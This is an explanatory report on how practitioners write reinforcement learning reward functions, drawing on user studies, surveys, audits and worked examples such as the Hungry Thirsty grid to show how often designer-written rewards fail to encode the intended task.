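# How Practitioners Write Reward Functions: What User Studies and Audits Have Found

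## Reward functions, task metrics and the ways design practice is studied

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying things and receiving a number that scores the result. The program is the agent, the number is the reward, and the rule that produces the number at each step is the reward function. Engineers have used the method to play Go, run the cooling of data centres and fine-tune language models. Some tasks, such as games, already have a score. For most others, somebody has to write the reward function, and the agent then learns to maximise the reward as that person defined it.

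Reward design, the work of writing a reward function, received little study for a long time. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found only four paragraphs in the field's standard textbook about how to design a reward when no measure of success already exists. They also knew of no research into the consequences of practitioners' usual approach. Studies since then have been few and mostly small.

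### A small example

Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, use the example of an agent that moves around a grid with one goal cell. The state is the cell the agent is in, and the actions are moves north, south, east or west. A policy assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. The designer wants the agent to reach the goal as fast as possible from any cell.

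A learning algorithm judges a run by its return, the sum of the rewards along the way:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally, and at lower values later rewards count for less. The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over possible starting states and transitions, weighted by their probabilities.

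Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each move until it reaches the goal. With a discount factor γ of 1, a three-move route returns −3 and a seven-move route returns −7, so the shortest route has the highest return. If the agent instead receives 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, both routes return 1 when γ = 1, and the agent has no reason to prefer the shorter one. With γ = 0.9, the three-move route returns 0.81 and the seven-move route about 0.53. The discount factor therefore helps to define the task, even though practitioners often choose it to make learning easier.

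A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere is sparse. An agent that starts with random moves learns nothing from it until it happens to reach the goal, which can take very long on a large grid. A dense reward gives the agent information at most steps. A designer might, for example, give a reward of 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. As Knox points out, the return then counts moves towards the goal, and the task becomes to make as many of them as possible. An agent can do this by stepping forward and back forever. Discounting does not prevent this. At γ = 0.9, three direct moves to the goal return 2.71, while endless stepping forward and back returns 5.26.

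### Intent, metric and reward

The designer's wish, the measure of success and the reward are different things, which is easier to see with a robot arm than on the grid. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares automated methods for writing rewards, gives the example of an arm that should pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. That is the designer's wish. The task metric is the share of test attempts that end in a two-second hold, so eight successes in ten give 0.8. The training reward is the sum of three terms, for reaching the cube, lifting it and holding it.

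Any two of these can disagree. An arm that jerks about throughout a successful hold gets a full score on the metric, though the designer may well be unhappy with it. An arm that hovers beside the cube earns reward from the reaching term but scores zero on the metric.

Turning an objective into a metric is itself a design problem, because much of what people want cannot be measured directly. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose that designers ask why each objective matters until they reach a fundamental one, and then choose measurable stand-ins. For example, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", with trip duration in seconds as the stand-in. Their example stand-in for collisions, peak acceleration or jerk, fits less well because it would also penalise a car for braking hard to avoid hitting someone.

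Once researchers studying reward design fix a task metric, they can check a designer's reward function against it. The reward is valid if the best policy under it scores as high on the metric as any policy can. No comparable calculation can establish that the metric matches what the designer wants.

### The optimal reward problem

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed why training directly on the task metric can be the wrong choice. They were interested in animals, which evolve under pressure to reproduce but act on hunger, thirst and curiosity, so they used the word "fitness" for what this report calls the task metric.

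Their formal version starts from a learning agent A, a set of candidate reward functions and a distribution of environments in which the agent should do well. For a candidate R, one draws an environment, lets A learn in it with R, and records the whole history h of what happened. A fitness function F scores that history. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest expected score:

R* = arg max over R of E[F(h)]

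The agent learns only from R, not from F. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* states the problem in nearly the same way, except that its F scores the trained policy. When two rewards lead to the same policy, the one that gets there faster scores higher only if F covers the whole history.

The best reward function for a given task metric depends on the learning context, meaning the algorithm, its settings and the environment. If a metric can be written as a sum of per-step rewards (not every metric can), an agent that immediately found the policy with the highest expected return would get the highest possible score by training on the metric itself. A different reward can therefore do better than such a metric only when the learner is limited, for example by too little time or too little exploration.

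Singh and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated world called Hungry Thirsty, a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gains one point of fitness for each step on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 per step. Drinking earns no fitness. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They trained agents over lifetimes of 75,000 steps using Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state.

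| Agent's condition | Fitness gained per step | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The gap of 0.04 between the two hungry conditions is in effect a bonus for drinking. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included such a bonus, and performance was sensitive to its size. When the bonus was too large, agents kept their thirst quenched but ate too rarely. The simplest reward function, positive when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly. The researchers suspected this was because it has no negative values. When the agent's initial estimates are close to zero, a small penalty makes the actions it has tried look worse than untried ones, which leads it to explore.

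In a second experiment the food was inside boxes. In one version, no food appeared until halfway through the agent's lifetime of 20,000 steps, so fitness was zero until then whatever the agent did. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent slightly more reward for a half-open box than for a closed one. Agents trained on it already knew how to open boxes when the food arrived.

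These are tiny worlds with a single learning algorithm, and a computer did the search exhaustively. They still show that a gap between reward and metric is not in itself a mistake. But the gap makes it harder to tell from a reward function what its designer wanted. A reward for drinking could mean that the designer values drinking, or only that the designer thinks the algorithm needs that reward to help it learn.

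### Textbook advice and the trial-and-error loop

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) begins from the rule in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." For example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning but not for capturing pieces. Otherwise, it may learn to capture pieces and still lose the game. Sutton and Barto would instead put knowledge of how to play into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates.

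Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give similar advice in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook. Their example is a vacuum cleaner whose designer measures performance by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. The machine can maximise this by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. Awarding a point for each clean square at each moment works better. Training on the original metric would not have helped, because the metric itself was at fault.

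Barto co-wrote both the textbook rule and the paper in which the best reward breaks it. The two positions are compatible because they use "reward" in different senses. In the textbook rule, the reward is the statement of the problem, while in the optimal reward problem it is a setting of the learner that can be adjusted like any other. Booth and colleagues note that Sutton and Barto depart from their own rule once, when they add a bonus to the reward to encourage exploration.

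Practitioners commonly use a single function for both purposes and arrive at it by trial and error. Knox sets out the process in four steps:

1. Write a candidate problem, including the reward function.
2. Pick a learning algorithm to test it with.
3. Train a policy.
4. If the policy is not right, change the problem, especially the reward, and repeat.

Some researchers jokingly call this loop "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method of numerical optimisation. The name is fairly accurate, because the loop is a manual search for the R* of Singh and colleagues. The designer tries a handful of candidates, usually in one learning context, and often judges the results by eye instead of using F.

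Designing a reward by trial and error obscures the reason for each change. A policy can look wrong because the reward describes the task badly or because the algorithm has failed to learn from a good reward, and the designer edits the same code in either case. Knox and colleagues object that designers should not change the statement of a problem to suit one candidate solution. They accept trial and error in two situations, when tuning reward shaping (extra reward meant to guide learning) and when correcting the reward because an agent's behaviour has changed the designer's understanding of what counts as success.

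### How researchers study design practice

Evidence about designers comes from observed sessions, audits of published rewards, surveys, forum posts and interviews. They differ in what they can detect.

In an observed session, researchers set a task and watch practitioners write a reward for it, as Booth and colleagues did with 30 experts who spoke aloud while they worked. The researchers know the task metric, so they can test every draft against it. They also see discarded drafts and hear participants' reasons, which rarely appear in published papers. The tasks are less realistic, however, because agents have to train within minutes for a participant to test and revise a reward several times in an hour. Booth and colleagues also concede that their method would not readily carry over to work where the metric is hard to specify. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes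 an attempt to get closer to practice, in which 11 practitioners tuned the weights of a reward from scratch in a more complex environment. Earlier studies of the same design aid had only asked people to choose between two finished rewards. Even so, most other design tools needed too much training time for an interactive study, and a study of 11 people divided between conditions can detect only large effects.

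Auditors take a published reward function and calculate which of two behaviours earns the higher return, as Knox and colleagues did for papers on autonomous driving. The reward functions come from real projects, and anyone can repeat the calculation. However, a paper normally gives only the final version, without the reasons for it, and Knox and colleagues had to write to authors for missing details. Auditors also have to judge what the designer wanted, so audits are most convincing when nobody would dispute which outcome is better, such as a parked car or a crashed one.

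Surveys are the natural way to measure how common a practice is. Booth and colleagues asked 24 practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward. Such answers depend on memory and on how people like to describe their work, and they do not show whether the reward was any good. With only 24 answers, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way on a share near one half.

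Developers write forum posts when they are stuck, without prompting from researchers. *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development* (2023) sorted 927 posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, into types of difficulty, and checked the scheme with a survey of 65 developers. Posts are good evidence of problems that developers notice, but this method will miss errors they don't notice, such as when an agent trains smoothly on the wrong reward.

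Interviews matter most for work that companies keep private, such as building training tasks for language models. The reward in these tasks often comes from a grader, which is a program, test suite or judging model that scores the model's attempt. People who build the tasks can describe pressures and failures that no publication records. But they choose what to tell, and an outsider usually cannot inspect the grader to check their account.

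## What experts do when they write a reward

### How common trial and error is

Most experts write rewards by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies and from two US research universities. All of them had designed a reward function in the past year, and half had designed their most recent one for a robotics task. Twenty-two (92%) said they had refined their latest reward by trial and error. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 98%.

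Knox and colleagues heard the same from researchers who had applied reinforcement learning to autonomous driving. They reviewed 19 papers, and the researchers who wrote eight of them explained how they had designed the reward. In all eight cases, the researchers had started with a weighted sum of terms, then changed the weights or the terms until the algorithm learned a policy that satisfied them. Booth and colleagues cite this result as if it held for all 19 papers, but the review doesn't describe how the rewards in the other 11 were designed.

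Published code sometimes shows how a reward was developed. *Eureka* (2023), which introduced a system that uses a language model to write reward code, reprints a human-written reward for a simulated task in which robot hands push a block. The programmer disabled whole blocks of reward terms but left them in the file as comments, so a reader can see which ideas they dropped, though not why. People have kept working this way since such systems arrived, and in October 2026 *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* still described the work as laborious and error-prone even for experts.

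Booth and colleagues also asked their 24 respondents how they had gone about each stage. Respondents could give several answers.

| Stage | Answers, with number of respondents |
|---|---|
| Writing the first version | Intuition about how the agent would learn (15); a reward someone else had written (15); knowledge of how the agent should behave (13); a performance objective (10); learning from demonstrations (6) |
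| Judging the result | Watching the agent after training (18); plotting a performance metric (15); watching it during training (12); plotting the return (6); scoring example runs (2) |
| Reacting to poor behaviour | Changed the reward to get past a plateau (13); changed the algorithm or its settings to get past a plateau (11); changed the reward to close a loophole (7); saw no poor behaviour (4) |

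Only 10 people began with a performance objective, as the textbooks advise. More began with ideas about how the agent should behave, which the textbooks warn against. Six people plotted the return, a measure that changes whenever the reward does. If a designer doubles every number in a reward, the return doubles too, even though the agent may behave exactly as before.

In the answers about poor behaviour, nearly twice as many respondents had changed the reward because learning had stalled as because the agent had found a loophole. These answers matter most for anyone who wants to read a reward as a statement of intent, since many of the edits may have had little to do with what the designer wanted.

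### What developers find difficult

Rewards were also the most common of the 21 challenges in *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development*, reported by 86% of the 65 developers surveyed. Of those who had trouble with rewards, 68% called the problem major or critical, and 44% said it took a high level of effort to solve. Most respondents were experienced, and 46% had worked in the field for more than three years. But the sample was small and self-selected. The researchers had collected 2,531 email addresses from projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and people with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

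The survey asked only whether a developer had faced trouble with rewards, how severe it was and how much effort it took. The 86% therefore shows that people find rewards hard, but not what goes wrong. The Stack Overflow posts the study collected are more specific. In one, a developer was building a program to play the video game Flappy Bird. The program could already turn the screen into an array of numbers, but the developer didn't know how to get from that array to a reward for scoring a point or a penalty for dying. Another problem in the same category is omitting a penalty for each time step, which can leave an agent with no reason to hurry.

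These are mostly implementation problems. The researchers put conceptual questions, such as how to formulate a reward for a particular problem, in a separate category with questions about states and actions, so their categories don't show how often developers ask what to reward.

Developers complain about rewards far more often in the survey than in their posts. Judging by the study's percentages, fewer than 8% of the posts fall in the reward category, compared with 28.6% for questions about theory. The researchers suggest that beginners ask about theory, while experienced developers struggle to find solutions for their particular problems. The gap may also be partly due to how they chose the posts. They kept only the 927 of 3,083 questions that had an accepted answer, and it is easier to explain a formula online than the odd behaviour of someone else's agent.

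### Thirty experts and a small grid

To see how people work, Booth and colleagues ran two pilot sessions and then observed 30 participants from four US research universities, recruited through mailing lists and faculty members. Participants counted as experts if they had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a class that covered it in depth. The group consisted of one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five research master's students and seven advanced undergraduates.

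Each session lasted an hour, and 19 of the 30 took place in person. Participants received $40. They worked in a notebook, a web page that mixes text with runnable code, and spoke aloud while an experimenter took notes and occasionally asked what they were trying to do. Their task was to train the best agent they could, using any reward function, learning algorithm and settings they chose, including the discount factor. The reward came first in the notebook in some sessions and the algorithm came first in others, to avoid pushing participants towards trial and error.

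During training, the notebook plotted the task metric, the return under the participant's own reward, and a map of where the agent spent its time. Participants could stop a run early, watch a trained agent, or review earlier attempts. After 55 minutes they submitted their best combination. The researchers then trained a new agent with it, and participants whose agents finished in the top ten received another $10.

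The task was a version of Hungry Thirsty, the food-and-water grid that Singh and colleagues had used. As in their version, the task metric is the number of steps without hunger, the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and thirst returns with a probability of 10% per step after a drink. In this version, each run lasts 200 steps, walls block some moves, and eating keeps hunger away for a single step.

A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and goes back to the water. This is much harder when the food and water are far apart. In the worst layout of the 6 × 6 grid, they are 16 steps apart, and the agent has only about a one in five chance (0.9¹⁶) of reaching the food before it is thirsty again. The first 12 participants struggled on this grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 version, where the longest distance is nine steps and the chance is about two in five.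 The food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained a new agent, so a good reward had to work for all 12 possible layouts.

Participants wrote the reward as four numbers between −1 and 1, [a, b, c, d], one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The settings also included a reward scaling factor. The table shows the condition each number applies to, the values that would reproduce the task metric, and the values that one participant, P28, submitted.

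| Number | Agent's condition | Task metric | P28's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| b | Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| c | Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | −0.25 |
| d | Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |

Without discounting, the return of a run is

G = a·n₁ + b·n₂ + c·n₃ + d·n₄

where n₁ to n₄ are the numbers of steps the agent spends in each condition, which always add up to 200. With the reward [0, 0, 1, 1], the return is the task metric itself. Participants could therefore have copied the goal straight into the reward. P28's numbers do something else. They penalise the agent for being fed but thirsty, a condition that earns a full point on the metric, and they penalise it less for being hungry with its thirst quenched.

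### How the participants worked

Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 28 of the 30 (93%) tried at least two. Almost all participants (97%) shaped the reward, although the task did not require it, since every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain metric, [0, 0, 1, 1]. In the researchers' later tests with two of the algorithms, PPO and A2C, the plain metric did better than all the other rewards they had kept from the sessions.

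Shaping is not in itself an error here. Booth and colleagues count penalties for hunger as shaping, but [−1, −1, 1, 1] penalises hunger without changing the task. It doubles the metric and subtracts 1 at every step. Because all runs have the same length, the subtraction lowers every return by the same amount and keeps the policies in the same order. Treating the two hungry conditions differently, or the two fed ones, is riskier because the agent can then gain by trading one condition for another. Fifty-three percent of participants ended up with a reward that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts.

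The researchers used thematic analysis, a method for finding patterns in transcripts, to study how participants made their choices. They wrote a short summary of every statement, grouped the 990 summaries into 212 detailed themes and condensed those into 10 broad ones. They found that participants used six strategies: folklore, intuition, trial and error, hypotheses, random choice and reasoning. Many switched between several within the hour.

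Two participants chose the same setting for different reasons. P25 relied on folklore, saying "I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important." P27 reasoned that the scaling factor had to be very large "since you might only see little food." P28 mixed strategies within a single reward, reasoning about which conditions were worst and best and giving them −1 and 1, then picking a value described in the transcript as arbitrary and small for being fed but thirsty.

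About half of the participants (16) pointed out what they saw as an error at least once before changing the reward. P5, for example, realised that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too large, because the agent would keep receiving it all the way back to the water. This is a sound reason for an edit because it follows from how the agent adds up rewards. Another 12 participants changed their reward without ever naming a fault in it. Some may have had reasons they did not say aloud, but their behaviour is consistent with the survey, in which many people changed the reward simply because the agent had stopped improving.

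### How far the results carry

All the participants came from universities, most were students, and a single class was enough to qualify. Engineers who have shipped several trained systems might do better. But PhD students probably write many of the rewards in published research, so the sample is closer to academic practice than to industry practice.

The task was also far simpler than most real ones. The researchers told participants exactly what the metric was, and participants had only four numbers to choose. The designer of a driving reward has to decide what to measure before setting any weights, usually without an agreed metric to check the result against. If people add unneeded hints and write faulty rewards on a small grid, they seem unlikely to stop on a harder task. But a single toy task can't show how often they would do so elsewhere. The 53% depends on the layouts of this particular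 world, and Booth and colleagues say that other domains need study.

The time limit matters more for how people worked. On the researchers' own machine, a full training run of 5,000 episodes took about three minutes with the algorithm DDQN and eight and a half with A2C, so participants could fit only a handful of attempts into an hour. Someone with a week might work out the best policy for a reward on paper, or try 50 rewards instead of four. The notebook also required every participant to train at least three agents. The experimenter said they could train the same one three times, but the rule may still have raised the 93% by encouraging some people to change something between runs.

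The prize also encouraged hints, because it went to the agents that performed best with the participant's own algorithm and settings, and shaped rewards let many algorithms learn this task faster. Participants had no incentive to write a reward that would work with a different algorithm, and most who revised a usable reward ended up with one that did worse than an earlier draft with at least one algorithm. The prize was only $10, however, and researchers have a similar incentive when they publish, since they normally want good results from the algorithm they are presenting.

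The finding on trial and error is the most secure, because the survey and the driving authors support it with evidence from outside the laboratory. The 97% figure for shaping is less secure, because only 15 of 24 people in the survey said that they had shaped their latest reward. The two figures may also measure different things, as practitioners do not always recognise a hint in their own reward as shaping.

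### Other participants and other tasks

In a few other studies, researchers have watched people write rewards, mostly to test a tool or method. In *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (2018), non-expert developers had up to 45 minutes to write a shaping function in Java that would help an agent beat a basic learner. Because the researchers told the developers to write a shaping function, the study cannot show whether they would have added one on their own.

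*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) comes closer to ordinary practice. Fourteen robotics experts designed rewards for simplified driving tasks over four rounds, using three methods. There was no agreed metric, so the researchers checked the resulting behaviour for seven kinds of violation, such as collisions, leaving the track and stopping. Checking for violations is a practical way to study tasks where nobody can write down the true goal, but it catches only the faults the researchers thought to list.

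More recent experiments with practitioners are no larger than the earlier ones. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used Hungry Thirsty again, with 11 practitioners who chose between finished reward functions on behalf of a domain expert. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners tuned reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing.

Laypeople are easier to recruit than experts. *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* describes an online study in which 409 people programmed a simulated robot to do household tasks, some of them by specifying rewards. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, found that people without AI expertise strongly preferred to specify goals but were just as capable of writing and interpreting reward functions. This does not contradict the experts' poor results on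 the grid, because the study only compared goals with rewards, and people may be equally bad at both.

The largest source of human-written rewards may be AWS DeepRacer, Amazon's racing simulator for a small self-driving car, which has had its own yearly league. *MicroRacer* (2022) points out that the reward was essentially the only thing users could tune, and objects that this teaches the wrong lesson, because manipulating rewards is "a bad and easily biased way of teaching a behaviour." AWS itself introduces newcomers to shaping. The first example in its documentation is for time trials, where the aim is a fast lap. It rewards the car more the closer it stays to the centre line, although the fastest line through a bend usually cuts across the track.

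*Racing to build your AI skills* (Bromall, Mancini and colleagues, 2024) studied DeepRacer as a way to teach students about AI, but nobody seems to have published an audit of the rewards its users wrote. Researchers could retrain cars on a large sample of submitted rewards and use lap time, a clear task metric, to measure how often a hint makes a car slower. Such an audit would cover far more designers than any laboratory study has.

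## Rewards that do not encode the task

On the food-and-water grid, 53% of the experts wrote rewards that did not encode the task. This result does not depend on the learning algorithms they chose, because Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward. They counted a reward as valid for a layout if that policy got the highest possible score on the task metric, and as encoding the task if it was valid for all 12 layouts.

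### The validity test

The researchers computed these policies with value iteration, a method that needs the rules of the world but no training runs. It starts with a rough estimate V(s) of the return an agent can expect from each state s. It then goes through the states repeatedly and replaces each estimate with the best that any action offers:

V(s) ← max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × (average V of the next state)]

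Once the estimates stop changing, the best policy is to take the action with the highest estimated total reward in each state. This result doesn't depend on lucky exploration, so a bad policy suggests a fault in the problem the participant set.

For each layout, the researchers ran value iteration once with the plain metric and γ = 0.99, and once with the participant's reward and chosen discount factor. They then ran both policies for 100 test episodes with the same random seed and compared the totals.

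The test used each participant's own discount factor, so some participants may have failed because of the discount factor they chose rather than their four reward values. Knox illustrates the effect with an agent that can choose between two loops. One gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and the other gives 0 and then 2. The first is better when γ is below 0.5 and the second when it is above. Booth and colleagues don't say how many participants failed for this reason. Their test is also pass or fail, so a policy that falls slightly short counts the same as one in which the agent never eats.

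| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

The remaining 16 participants (53%) wrote rewards that did not encode the task. With a sample of 30, the true share among similar experts could plausibly be between 36% and 70%. The count for adjacent corners may be off by one, because an appendix to the paper gives six failures instead of five.

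Rani and colleagues also used value iteration to check rewards, in their case written by laypeople. In their main study 53% of the rewards were wrong, and in two follow-ups 33% were. The match with the experts' 53% is a coincidence. They tested whether the best policy reproduced the behaviour in a video, and their tasks had no chance events and did not allow an agent to get stuck in a loop, as it did on the grid.

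### One reward worked through

Participant P23, who had the 4 × 4 grid, submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], with the lowest reward for being hungry and thirsty and the highest for being neither. The reward is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners, three steps apart. When they are in opposite corners, nine steps apart, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink, which keeps the agent hungry but not thirsty.

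An agent at the water becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and then drinks again. On average, it spends ten steps without thirst for every thirsty one, so it earns roughly (10 × 0.5 − 0.05) / 11 = 0.45 per step.

Alternatively, the agent can travel between water and food. The chance of reaching food d steps away before becoming thirsty again is 0.9ᵈ, or 0.73 for three steps and 0.39 for nine. If the agent becomes thirsty on the way, it turns back. Otherwise, it eats ten times on average before it is thirsty and has to return. The table shows how the agent spends an average trip, from one drink to the next.

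| Agent's condition | P23's reward | Steps per trip, distance 3 | Steps per trip, distance 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 | 2.98 | 6.74 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 | 3.44 | 6.51 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1.0 | 6.56 | 3.49 |
| **Total steps** | | 13.71 | 17.13 |
| **Total reward** | | 8.50 | 6.60 |
| **Reward per step** | | 0.62 | 0.39 |

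Travelling earns 0.62 per step at a distance of three steps, which is more than drinking earns, but 0.39 at nine steps, which is less. The two plans earn the same at a distance between six and seven steps. These figures are approximate because they ignore discounting, the 200-step limit and the start of the run, but they agree with the exact test. Without the risk of thirst on the way to the food, travelling would earn 0.67 per step at three steps and 0.48 at nine, more than drinking in both layouts.

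At nine steps, travelling is clearly better by the task metric. An agent that travels is free of hunger for about 45 of the 200 steps, while one that only drinks is always hungry.

P23 could have repaired the reward function just by lowering the reward for being hungry but not thirsty from 0.5 to 0.25. Travelling nine steps would then earn 0.29 per step, compared with 0.22 for drinking. With the other three numbers unchanged, the highest value that still works is about 0.76 at three steps, 0.38 at nine, and 0.15 at 16, the longest distance on the larger grid. These limits depend on the distance and on how fast thirst returns, so a designer cannot find them by thinking about how pleasant it is to be hungry but not thirsty.

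### Whether the hard layouts were fair

Some participants may never have seen the layout on which their reward failed. Each training run used one randomly drawn layout, and eight of the 12 possible layouts put food and water in adjacent corners. Someone who trained only three agents, the minimum, had about a 30% chance of never seeing them in opposite corners. A reward like P23's could then have looked fine in every run. The prize also gave participants little reason to worry about this. If the researchers retrained each submission on one random layout, a reward that worked only for adjacent corners had a two in three chance of being tested on such a layout.

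But the instructions said the food and water would be in random corners, and participants could have written a reward that works in a hard layout without seeing one, just by copying the plain metric, [0, 0, 1, 1].

The objection does affect how to interpret the 53%, which is the share of experts whose reward failed somewhere in the range of situations they were given, including situations they may not have tried. Only 17% of experts submitted a reward that failed even in the easy layouts. The 53% figure is more relevant for most engineering purposes, because designers rarely get to test a reward in every situation where an agent will use it.

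### Ranking conditions by how good they seem

Booth and colleagues trace most of the invalid rewards to participants' habit of ranking the four conditions by how good they were. In the transcripts, 83% of participants said something that did this. P25 gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, the best condition, and −1 to being both, the worst, and judged it better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. The resulting reward was [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], and the researchers report that its best policy is to keep drinking indefinitely. By the approximation used for P23, this holds at nine steps, where drinking earns 0.18 per step and travelling loses 0.08. At three steps, travelling would earn 0.32 per step and be the better policy.

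Only about 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent is in each condition. Knox asks in his slides whether the word "reward" is partly to blame. In ordinary speech, a reward is a judgment that something was good. Motion planners use the term "cost" instead, and people are used to adding up costs.

It is plausible that ranking causes invalid rewards, but the evidence is indirect. Booth and colleagues don't report whether participants who ranked conditions failed more often than those who didn't. From the totals, at least nine people must have ranked the conditions and still submitted a reward that was valid in opposite corners. Knowing about accumulation also doesn't guarantee success. P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would stay at the water collecting it instead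 of looking for food, and that a penalty for being hungry and thirsty made this worse. The reward P23 submitted has both features. Booth and colleagues don't say when in the session P23 made the remark, so it may have come too late to act on.

### People who give rewards by hand

Laypeople show a similar habit when they train an agent by judging its behaviour as it happens. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied trainers who pressed one key to reward an agent and another to punish it. The agent learned to predict this feedback and used the prediction as its reward function. Earlier researchers had usually given such agents discount factors well below those in ordinary reinforcement learning, which made them short-sighted, but nobody had explained why this worked.

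Knox and Stone took recorded feedback from 19 people who had taught an agent to drive a simulated car up a hill, and trained new agents on each person's feedback with a range of discount factors. At γ = 1, none of the 19 sets of feedback produced an agent that ever reached the top, and at γ = 0.99 only one did. Agents with high discount factors collected more of the predicted reward but did worse at the task.

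This happens because people give more praise than punishment. An agent that can collect more praise than punishment by going round in a circle has a "positive circuit", and reaching the goal would end that supply of reward. At γ = 0.99, a circuit that gives a reward of 0.5 per step is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, which may be more than any route to the goal is worth. In a second experiment, trainers recruited online taught an agent to cross a small grid, and 86.6% of them created such a circuit. Unlike in the first experiment, the agents used the same discount factor in training and evaluation. They still reached the goal less often as the discount factor rose.

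The trainers adapted to the discount factor to some extent. With γ = 0, all of them gave more positive than negative reward, while at 0.99 and above most gave more negative reward. When Knox and Stone changed the task so that an agent reaching the goal returned to the start and continued, performance was generally good at every discount factor below 1. So people's feedback contains usable information about the goal, and much of the poor performance arose because reaching the goal cut off further reward. In the food-and-water grid, every run lasts 200 steps whatever the agent does. But P23's reward, like the trainers' feedback, gives an agent more for repeating a loop than for doing the task.

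Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. They suggest that people use rewards to tell the learner which behaviour is right, not to give it a quantity to maximise, and expect it to work out what they mean.

In the first experiment, 39 people helped to train virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. Participants saw 24 isolated moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. They also said which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would find worthwhile. The researchers used these answers to count the loops, or routes back to the starting point, that would be worthwhile by each participant's own standards. Thirty-six of the 39 participants gave responses that created at least one such loop. One loop went up the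 path and back through the garden, and it earned a dog an average of 1.2 points on a scale where the highest reward was worth 1.

The same pattern appeared when the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments (36 of 40 people) and when it offered only praise and scolding (35 of 40). Later experiments, including some in which the dogs learned from the feedback, had similar results. The habit may work well between people. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to be as effective as a harmful one.

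Neither study shows that experts write rewards for the same reason. Knox and Stone did not tell their trainers what number each key press produced, and the trainers reacted to behaviour they could see. Booth and colleagues' participants had studied reinforcement learning, knew that the agent would maximise a sum of rewards, and set the reward values in advance.

### Reward, value or advantage

One possibility is that designers have a coherent quantity in mind, but it is not a reward. Two candidates are value and advantage. The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state onwards if the agent acts as well as possible. The advantage of an action is

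A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. The best action has an advantage of zero, and any worse action has a negative one.

P25 was right to rank freedom from thirst above freedom from hunger if the ranking is read as a statement about value, meaning the agent's prospects. Two agents at the food, scored on the plain metric, illustrate this. One is hungry but not thirsty. The other has just eaten but is thirsty, so it has to go to the water before it can eat again. In its next ten steps, the first agent will on average score nine points and then be where the second agent is now. Ten steps are normally worth only about 5.3 points when food and water are three steps apart, so the first agent is better off by about 3.7 points. When they are nine steps apart, it is better off by about 6.7.

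Such a number fails as a reward because the agent receives it at every step. Being free of thirst is valuable because it lets the agent eat later, but P25's reward function rewards the agent for not being thirsty even if it never eats. A method that interpreted the numbers literally would infer that P25 cared more about thirst than about hunger.

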